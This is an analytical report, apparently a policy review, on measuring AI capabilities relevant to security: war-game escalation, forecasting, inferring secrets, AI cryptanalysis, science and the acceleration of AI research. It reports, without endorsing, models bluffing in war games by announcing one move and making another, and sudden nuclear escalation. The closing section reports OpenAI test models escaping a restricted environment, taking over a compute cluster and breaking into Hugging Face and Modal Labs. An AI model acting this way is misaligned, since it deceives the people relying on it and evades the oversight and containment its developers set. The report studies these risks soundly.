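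Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students about as often as random choices would. It is unclear how much this matters, because two groups of students might also disagree with each other. Running each exercise with several groups of students would give a fairer standard.

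Students also lack officials' experience. Payne cites an earlier exercise about a crisis between the United States and China, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. That is a reason to distrust the models' advice, but it doesn't show whether the models or the experts would have handled the crisis better.

None of these studies measures whether AI can outplan a skilled person. Agreeing with people doesn't demonstrate skill, and the win rates in Payne's tournament only compare models with one another. The closest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. An AI system reached human-level play in 2022, but unlike a real crisis, Diplomacy has fixed rules and a board that everyone can see.

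### From a game to a real crisis

A war game can be useful without predicting anything. In 1983, an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, showing officials how a plan they trusted might fail. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

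Games with AI players can expose failures in the same way. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that exposing failures is the proper use of open-ended war games today, and that passing one does not show that a system is safe to rely on. Even a hundred games without a disaster would test only the situations the designers thought of.

Real crises also involve kinds of false information that a game may leave out. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. The report was wrong, and according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst had used a language model to produce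 it. The account rests on four anonymous sources and does not establish how much of the error came from the model and how much from the analyst.

In Payne's games, deception mostly meant announcing one move and making another. Claude did this selectively. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the escalation scale its actions went beyond its announcements 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that models can bluff. The ship incident instead tests whether models can notice that an alarming report is false before anyone acts on it.

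Speed is another difference. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. A game with fixed turns gives both sides the same time to think and cannot show whether either would have used a delay to find a way out of the crisis.

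### Forecasting real events

In a forecasting test, a model gives the probability of an event, such as a change of government by a certain date, and testers score it when they know the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04, while one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

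Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that, within the previous year, AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that even experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. Superforecasters, the rare people who predict world events unusually well, are a harder standard to match.

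Models can also be compared with human bettors. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites a test of seven models on about 38,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Only two of the models made a profit. Making a profit generally requires knowing something the market price does not already reflect, so most of the models probably added little to what bettors knew. But profits also depend on when a model bets, how much it stakes and how much risk it takes, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) points out, so the result does not measure accuracy alone.

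The main threat to these tests is leakage, where a model has already seen the answer. Testers can avoid it by asking about events that have not happened yet, but then they have to wait for the results. They can work faster by asking about past events and giving the model only documents from before the outcome. One such test has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and a fixed set of documents. The events were over by the end of that year, so any model trained on later data may know the answers.

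If the model can search the web, testers also need a filter that blocks later pages. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents gather background articles and check one another's work for information from the future. Forty-seven specialists audited 500 tasks and found that the system had cut leakage from 8.6 to 1.6 per cent.

Even a little leakage can distort a comparison. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but the answers to 8.6 per cent of the questions have leaked and it gets those exactly right. Its score would improve to 0.183 without any gain in skill. With leakage of 1.6 per cent, it would score 0.197.

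A good average score may also be a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts security events. According to *AIA Forecaster*, one of the main live tests includes questions about chess players' ratings, and another includes questions about podcast rankings. A forecaster can score well on rare events without giving any warning. If one border dispute in a hundred leads to war, someone who always answers 1 per cent gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.01.

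Similarly, the models in Payne's games usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but both rivals failed to anticipate GPT-5.2's sudden escalation near a deadline. In one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder move.

### Secrets about people

Working out what ministers decided in a closed meeting is like forecasting, except that the answer already exists and someone is trying to hide it. Often no single public fact reveals such a secret, but several together can. For example, if three unrelated facts about an unnamed person are each true of one person in a hundred, only one person in a million fits all three, which may be enough to identify someone in a large city.

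The same reasoning applies to decisions. An analyst starts with the odds that a government has approved an operation and multiplies them by the strength of each clue:

new odds = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here r is how many times more likely a clue is if the government has approved the operation than if it hasn't. If the analyst starts at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) and finds three independent clues, each with r = 3, the probability rises to 75 per cent. If all three clues repeat the same fact, it rises only to 25 per cent. If the government planted the clues, they may be worthless as evidence.

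AI could change this by making it easy to search huge amounts of public material for weak clues. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Pruet and colleagues also cite research that used statistical methods and AI to draw strong inferences about people's behaviour and decisions. They give no success rates for identifying people, locating them or inferring private facts, so a government cannot use their paper to estimate how exposed its secrets are.

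A success rate would also need to come with a false-alarm rate. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 sites, of which ten hide something. If it finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it produces about 50 false alarms, and only about 15 per cent of the sites it flags actually hide something. An intelligence agency might still use such a list to decide where to look, but the list would be a poor basis for an attack.

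Developers could measure this ability without exposing anyone against their will. An organisation could agree to seal a record of its decisions, and approved researchers could then test whether a model can infer those decisions from public information. They could publish the success and false alarm rates but keep the clues the model used private. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years, so researchers should repeat the test with each new generation of models to see how quickly such secrets are becoming easier to guess.

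### What developers could measure next

Developers could measure planning depth with games whose traps become visible only after a known number of decisions. They could record the deepest trap a model reliably avoids at different levels of inference compute, which would provide some of the missing data on whether extra compute brings sudden gains in strategy. Having human planning staffs play the same games would show whether AI plans further ahead than people.

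Existing experiments do not cleanly isolate the effect of time pressure. Developers could run one scenario in four versions, with or without a deadline and with or without an order to win. This would separate the effect that Payne attributes to deadlines from the one that League and Dawson attribute to objectives. About 40 independent games with a deadline and 40 without would usually be enough to detect a difference between nuclear use in 80 per cent of games and in 50 per cent, and models can play that many games more easily than humans can.

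Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios, which would show whether the models' advice is unusual. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the behaviour of eight models in a game about Greenland with historical records of how states behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The models' training data probably includes accounts of many of those disputes, so designers would have to disguise any they reuse, for the same reason that forecasters guard against leakage.

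To test whether a model helps analysts detect deception, testers could give analysts a set of intelligence reports, some containing planted falsehoods, and let half of them use the model. They would record how often each group catches the falsehoods, how long it takes and how often it rejects a true report. The last figure matters because a model that labels every report false would catch every falsehood but be useless. Intelligence agencies could supply realistic material from old cases, including ones in which a false report nearly led to the use of force.

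## What AI discoveries in cryptography and science show

When an AI model makes a discovery, it proves that the capability exists, without the doubts about how closely a practice network or a war game resembles the real world. One discovery does not show how often the model would succeed on similar problems, because developers announce their successes and rarely count their failed searches. Some of the clearest examples come from cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the mathematical methods that keep data secret or authentic. The Los Alamos paper used cryptanalysis in November 2025 to illustrate how AI might change the economics of research. About a year later, AI developers' findings led the US government to issue a public warning.

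### The price of an attempt

Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians who each earn $20,000 a month and look for a faster way to factor large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. If a very efficient team has one promising idea a year, that idea costs $1.44 million in salaries. Generous and colleagues estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new factoring methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars, which is 30 cents per method if the total is $300.

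AI is the better buy if it produces more successes per dollar. Let c be the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance that it works. AI comes out ahead if

p(AI) > p(team) × (c(AI) + v) / (c(team) + v)

If one in a hundred of the team's ideas works, the success rate AI needs depends heavily on how much effort it takes to check an answer.

| How someone checks each attempt | Cost of the check | Success rate at which AI breaks even |
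|---|---|---|
| A computer does it, at no extra cost | $0 | 1 in 480 million |
| One expert spends an hour | $125 | 1 in 1.15 million |
| Two experts spend a month | $40,000 | 1 in 3,700 |

This is why Generous and colleagues favour problems like factoring, where anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. A cheap check must also be accurate. If an automatic check wrongly passes one bad idea in a hundred, a million attempts will cost $300,000 to generate and leave about 10,000 false alarms. Having an expert spend an hour on each will cost another $1.25 million.

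The calculation also treats attempts as independent. A thousand attempts by one model may be variations on a few ideas, and if the model cannot produce the right approach, more attempts will not solve the problem.

### Two attacks for $100,000 each

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two real attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found, each for about $100,000 in model use.

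One discovery concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method of proving who sent a message or a piece of software. HAWK's designers built it to resist future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. It had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Mythos Preview found a faster attack in 60 hours. The Anthropic researcher who worked with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

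Breaking a cryptographic scheme with n bits of strength takes about 2^n steps, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, an attack would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the strength their designers intended. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so longer keys remove much of the reason to choose it.

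The other attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. One version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview attacked a reduced form with seven, which cryptographers study to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The model made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

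The HAWK result is much more important than the AES result, which modestly improves on work from 2013 and relies on an attack that nobody can run to confirm it. The HAWK result seriously weakened a scheme that might have become a standard, and anyone can confirm it by running the code to see whether it recovers a key.

For the HAWK attack, Mythos Preview used tools that specialists already had, but combined them more thoroughly than anyone had before. The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This fits a study by Sourati and Evans, cited by Generous and colleagues. It found that important materials discoveries slowed by more than half on average, and some by more than a decade, when the people who knew different parts of an answer were several contacts apart. A model trained on a wide range of work in every field does not depend on such contacts to bring those parts together.

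The results also suggest that public-key methods are most at risk. These methods let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, but they need mathematical structure that an attacker might exploit. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy and have little such structure. Public-key methods also depend on a handful of problems that are assumed, but not proved, to be hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might prove those assumptions wrong.

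### What the two attacks cost in full

The Los Alamos paper's hypothetical team could work for 25 days on $100,000, which is more than 300 times the price of the paper's thousand quick attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded by reading the literature, running experiments and working on ideas for days, so its results do not confirm that making huge numbers of cheap guesses is a good way to make discoveries.

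Checking the AES attack added to its cost. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the attack, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This case belongs in the bottom row of the table, where AI loses most of its cost advantage. Anthropic expects cryptographers to become the bottleneck as models produce more results of this kind.

Failed searches could make the true price higher. If Anthropic had also spent $100,000 on each of nine other schemes and found nothing, one discovery would have cost $1 million. Anthropic's announcement does not give the amount spent on failed searches, but it lists weaker results. Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best attack known before was far from practical. Its gains on three other methods were less than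 tenfold.

Testing models on a fixed list of targets would better show how often they succeed. Anthropic and researchers at three universities have built such a list, CryptanalysisBench, which packages many ciphers so that anyone can test a model on them. If a developer published its result and the computing used for every cipher on the list, including the failures, governments would know how often its model succeeds and how much the attempts cost.

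The AES work also shows how much a result can depend on elicitation. At first, the model made no serious attempt at the problem because it concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A tester who stopped there would have recorded that the model could not do so. The researcher told the model that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. It found the attack after a few more encouraging messages and a billion tokens of output.

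### The events of December 2026

By the end of the year, developers had moved from proposed and shortened cryptographic schemes to ones that people use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks with the US government had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

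That belief is a forecast, and the companies could test it without breaking a real key. They could attack short keys of increasing length and measure how quickly the required computation grows. Government scientists could then estimate how much computation breaking a full-length key would take and compare it with the computing power a rival has.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, joined two other US bodies in a public statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to remove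 several unapproved methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies backed a faster move to post-quantum cryptography the same day.

Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. These two public-key methods protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments.

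Just before the warning, on 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused its cryptography research, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). After the warning, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. By 8 December, the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, so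 it remains uncertain whether there was a pause and what its terms were.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They are restricting access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

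Outsiders cannot check an unpublished finding, but other evidence supports this one. The NSA briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Both companies are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later. That is expensive, so a company would be unlikely to do it for publicity.

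### Counting weaknesses that nobody has found

Because two companies searched separately, the US government may be able to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one company finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = a × b / m

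If one company listed 10 weaknesses, the other listed 8, and 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20. The companies would have found 14 of them, leaving about 6. The true number would probably be higher, because both companies would tend to find the easy ones and use similar models. Neither company has said publicly how many weaknesses it found or whether they both found the same ones.

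A large overlap would also suggest that defenders can expect weaknesses to stay secret for less time. If two companies working independently find the same weakness within months of each other, a third with a similar model may soon find it too. OpenAI's list of questions includes how long such secrets can be expected to last.

### Warning defenders without helping attackers

Late warnings do more harm in cryptography than in most of computer security. A company that fixes a software flaw late is still safer from then on, but new encryption can't protect a message that a spy has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. If messages must stay secret for S years and a government needs M more years to replace its old encryption, the old encryption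 must hold for S + M years from now. For example, if a list of agents' names must stay secret for 30 years and is sent just before a network switches in 2030, the old encryption must hold until 2060.

But attackers also learn from a warning where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks a $10 million search has a one in a thousand chance of finding a useful weakness. The expected cost of finding one is then $10 billion, and the rival may not bother. If an announcement raises the chance to one in ten, the expected cost falls to $100 million. Just knowing that a weakness exists could make a search worthwhile, and each hint about the type of method narrows the search further.

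The conflict is easier to manage in this case because the remedy gives less away. Attackers can often find a flaw by studying the software patch that fixes it. A move from RSA to a post-quantum method reveals much less, since governments had planned it for years because of quantum computers. Defenders can therefore act without knowing the details. An order President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

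A discovery that also affected the new methods would be harder to deal with. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods, after sharing them with outside cryptographers and the government. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists, but Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, as the real measure of readiness. An organisation that spends years moving to a new method and cannot move again would still be exposed if that method were broken.

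Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack in full because nobody was using HAWK. It told the designers in June and the public in July. In the December case, millions of systems depended on the affected methods, so the companies released only the warning. Withholding the details protects users, but it also deprives planners of the facts they would most like to have, such as which models made the discoveries, how much computing they used and how many searches failed. Officials with clearance could receive this information in confidence.

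### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, accepts caution about publishing but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. It also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

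The argument is strong if rivals can make the discoveries themselves, but weaker if they would have to steal them. According to VandeHei, officials fear that China could take the American companies' work, and more research would mean more to steal. A government that sees theft as the main danger has reason to confine the work to a few well-guarded teams, while one more worried about independent discovery should want the weaknesses found as soon as possible. The overlap between the two companies' lists would help show which danger is greater.

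The NSA may want to exploit a cryptographic weakness as well as repair it. Reuters reported that the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI codebreaking, give it a first look at important findings and limit what commercial users can do. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts said research controls would harm national security. A first look would give the government better evidence, but a clearance requirement would leave fewer people able to point out when the government had misread it.

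### Mathematics and protein design

Progress in mathematics gave some early indication that AI would advance in cryptanalysis, which uses many of the same skills. According to Anthropic, earlier in 2026 Google's Gemini solved a number of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, an OpenAI model settled his unit distance conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

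The proof of the Riemann hypothesis filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified it the next day. Checking the much smaller AES result had taken two people nearly a month. If models learned to write their attacks in a form that a computer can check, cryptanalysis would move towards the top row of the cost table. Experts would still have to confirm that the computer had checked the right claim.

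Famous proofs are also selected successes, but OpenAI has provided something closer to a success rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The company reported solutions or progress on 372, about 9 per cent. That rate includes partial solutions and depends on who chose the problems. It could be higher with more effort, because one prompt is very little elicitation compared with the week that Mythos Preview spent on AES.

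Protein designs have to be tested in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models can design proteins meant to attach to chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply and select candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If designs succeed independently at that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that attaches. Attaching to a target is an early step towards a medicine or a sensor, and later steps take much longer to test.

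### Can AI repeat research it has never seen?

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies technological progress, tested whether frontier models could independently reproduce difficult scientific papers that the models had never seen. Gabriel Manso presented the work at an OpenAI event in June. Pruet (2026) reports in *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum* that Manso found the GPT-5 series had recently made it possible to reproduce many papers. Pruet doesn't give a success rate, so it is unclear what share of the papers this was.

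If a model is asked to reproduce research from papers it hasn't seen, it can't recall the results from its training data, and choosing the papers in advance would reveal failures as well as successes. This makes the test better than a collection of announced discoveries for estimating how common a capability is. But reproducing research is easier than doing it for the first time, because the original scientists had already found a question worth asking and shown that it had an answer. A harder version would give the model only the question and the data available before the work began.

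At the same event, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory showed AI agents that read a paper, write and run the code, and test whether the evidence supports the paper's conclusions. This works for research that is mainly computing, but an agent cannot repeat a deep-ocean measurement in the same way.

### Science with slow experiments

The directors of the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, Kim Budil and Thom Mason, argued at the event that AI will accelerate science on a scale comparable to the rise of large national research programmes in the twentieth century. Neil Thompson of MIT presented studies suggesting that existing models could speed up innovation. Materials scientists were more guarded. They saw promise in the search for better superconductors and stronger magnets, both relevant to the submarine sensors in OpenAI's thought experiment, but Pruet notes that a breakthrough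 is not guaranteed. They said one of the hardest problems is predicting how to make a promising material that a computer has suggested.

AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to experimental science because of the cost of testing. Suppose it costs $5,000 to make and measure one new material, and one candidate in a thousand works. Each success then costs $5 million. Using AI to generate ideas for free would hardly change that figure, because almost all the money goes on tests. But if AI picked better candidates, so that one in a hundred worked, each success would cost $500,000. At the 11 per cent success rate that OpenAI reported for proteins, it would cost about $45,000.

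AI can therefore speed up mathematics by making more attempts, but in materials and sensing it has to make better attempts or make the tests cheaper. Rus Hemley of the University of Illinois Chicago suggested that if AI filled the gaps in the quantum theory of materials, scientists could design materials instead of finding them largely by trial and error. A more accurate theory would let a computer reject most bad candidates before anyone made them. The mathematical results are some reason to think that AI could help with such a theory, but they are weak evidence about how quickly a crystal will grow or whether a sensor will survive at sea.

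### A study that would measure the effect

Developers could begin with experiments that laboratories have finished but not published, because laboratory notebooks include failures as well as successes and the results cannot have been in a model's training data. For example, a laboratory might have tried 100 materials and found 10 that worked. A model and a group of experts would each receive descriptions of all 100 and choose the 10 most likely to work. If three of the experts' choices and six of the model's had worked, using the model's choices instead of the experts' would halve the number of tests needed for each success. Researchers could repeat this comparison within days of a new model's release.

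Choosing well on paper may still not speed up a real project, so a controlled trial should follow. Sensor and materials laboratories would propose projects with a clear milestone, such as a magnetic sensor that reaches a set sensitivity at a set temperature. The organisers would randomly choose which projects could use a frontier model with a generous computing budget. All projects would have equal funding and access to equipment, and an outside laboratory would measure the finished devices without knowing which teams had used AI.

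The size of trial needed depends on the outcome it measures. Detecting a rise in the share of successful projects from 20 to 40 per cent would require about 80 projects in each group. The trial could be smaller if it measured the time taken to reach a milestone that nearly every team can reach. If about a third of projects normally take less than half or more than twice the typical time, fewer than 20 projects in each group would usually be enough to detect a halving of the typical time.

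Each team should also record how much time it spends thinking, computing, building and waiting for equipment. The models in the trial would be out of date by the time it ended, but a furnace that takes three weeks to grow a crystal will probably still take three weeks with newer models.

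## What developers' own records show

AI developers can observe how AI is changing AI research without running a trial, because their own staff do this research and their computers record much of the work. Developers also keep logs of what their models do inside the company and what customers do with them. These records cover months of ordinary use, which no controlled test does. But the companies decide what to count and how much of it to publish.

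### Measures of research speed

The pace of AI research matters to defence planners because it affects how soon AI's hacking or codebreaking abilities will next jump. One question in Anthropic's agenda is how to measure that pace, and developers already record several possible measures.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much of the work AI has taken over | Something other than coding may be holding research back |
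| Share of work that needs human steering | How close AI is to working alone | A quick glance and a decisive correction may count the same |
| Experiments per researcher | How fast teams test ideas | The experiments may be smaller or less promising, or the company may have bought more computers |
| Capability gained per unit of training compute | How fast methods are improving | Test scores may not reflect useful ability, and outsiders rarely know the compute |

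If coding takes half of researchers' time, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding could at most double the number of projects they finish. The amount of code they write could also at most double, if each project needs a fixed amount. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's code output, using assumptions that some METR colleagues reject. If such a company wrote four times as much code, at least half of it would go to something other than finishing projects at the old rate of code per project. For example, staff might be testing ideas that were previously not worth the effort, and finding good ones about as often as before.

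The last measure comes closest to what planners want to know, but it has to be compared with earlier years. A company that matches last year's best score with a quarter of the training compute has made its methods four times as efficient. Its progress has sped up only if its methods improved more slowly in earlier years.

Companies can also ask their staff how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its employees felt about four times as productive with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the figure and asks how Anthropic worded its question to staff and how long they spent answering it. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether "four times" refers to coding, to a person's whole job or to the company's progress.

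### Google's finding and its chief's remarks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

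The first measure in the table was therefore high at Google, although overall progress had barely changed. This can happen if the work people still do limits how fast the whole process moves.

Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links the remark to a faster launch schedule. The two statements may both be true. AI could have begun to contribute more with the models Google launched that autumn, or it could do a large share of the work without speeding up research, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Frequent launches are also weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release smaller improvements more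 often.

Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement, so the October finding is stronger evidence about the period it covers. Google could resolve much of the question by repeating the analysis for its November models.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic's records suggest a larger effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October 2026, and studied its data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

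The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

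METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which on a simple reading means that AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. That guess is much less certain than the measured rise in scores. Interviews and internal data can show that Anthropic was using AI when progress sped up, but not how fast it would have progressed without AI over the same months.

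Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but the missing evidence includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, which planners would especially want to see.

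In the public version of an earlier document, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but officials who saw only that version could have assumed a much smaller number.

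The difference affects when a company should take extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's uneven success rates

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

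In November, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only about 25 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If nine in ten tasks were checks and the rest were complex coding, it would be 74 per cent, but the same agents would succeed at only 30 per cent if the proportions were reversed.

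OpenAI sorted its November measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run and a capability index, but only the index measures what the research achieved. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as its measures of activity.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy research group, reviewed the evidence after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found empirical support for rapid automation but only limited evidence that it was speeding up progress in general capabilities. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. IFP added that even full automation might only sustain the current trend, for instance if useful data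 became scarce.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Inventing a method proved much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. How much AI speeds up a company's research therefore depends on how much of that research resembles the first task, which only the company's own records can show.

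### The breach of Hugging Face

Records can also reveal behaviour that nobody planned to test. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from a restricted environment and reached the internet. IFP recounts that several copies worked together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) also records a break-in to a customer's account at Modal Labs, a computing provider whose core platform was not breached.

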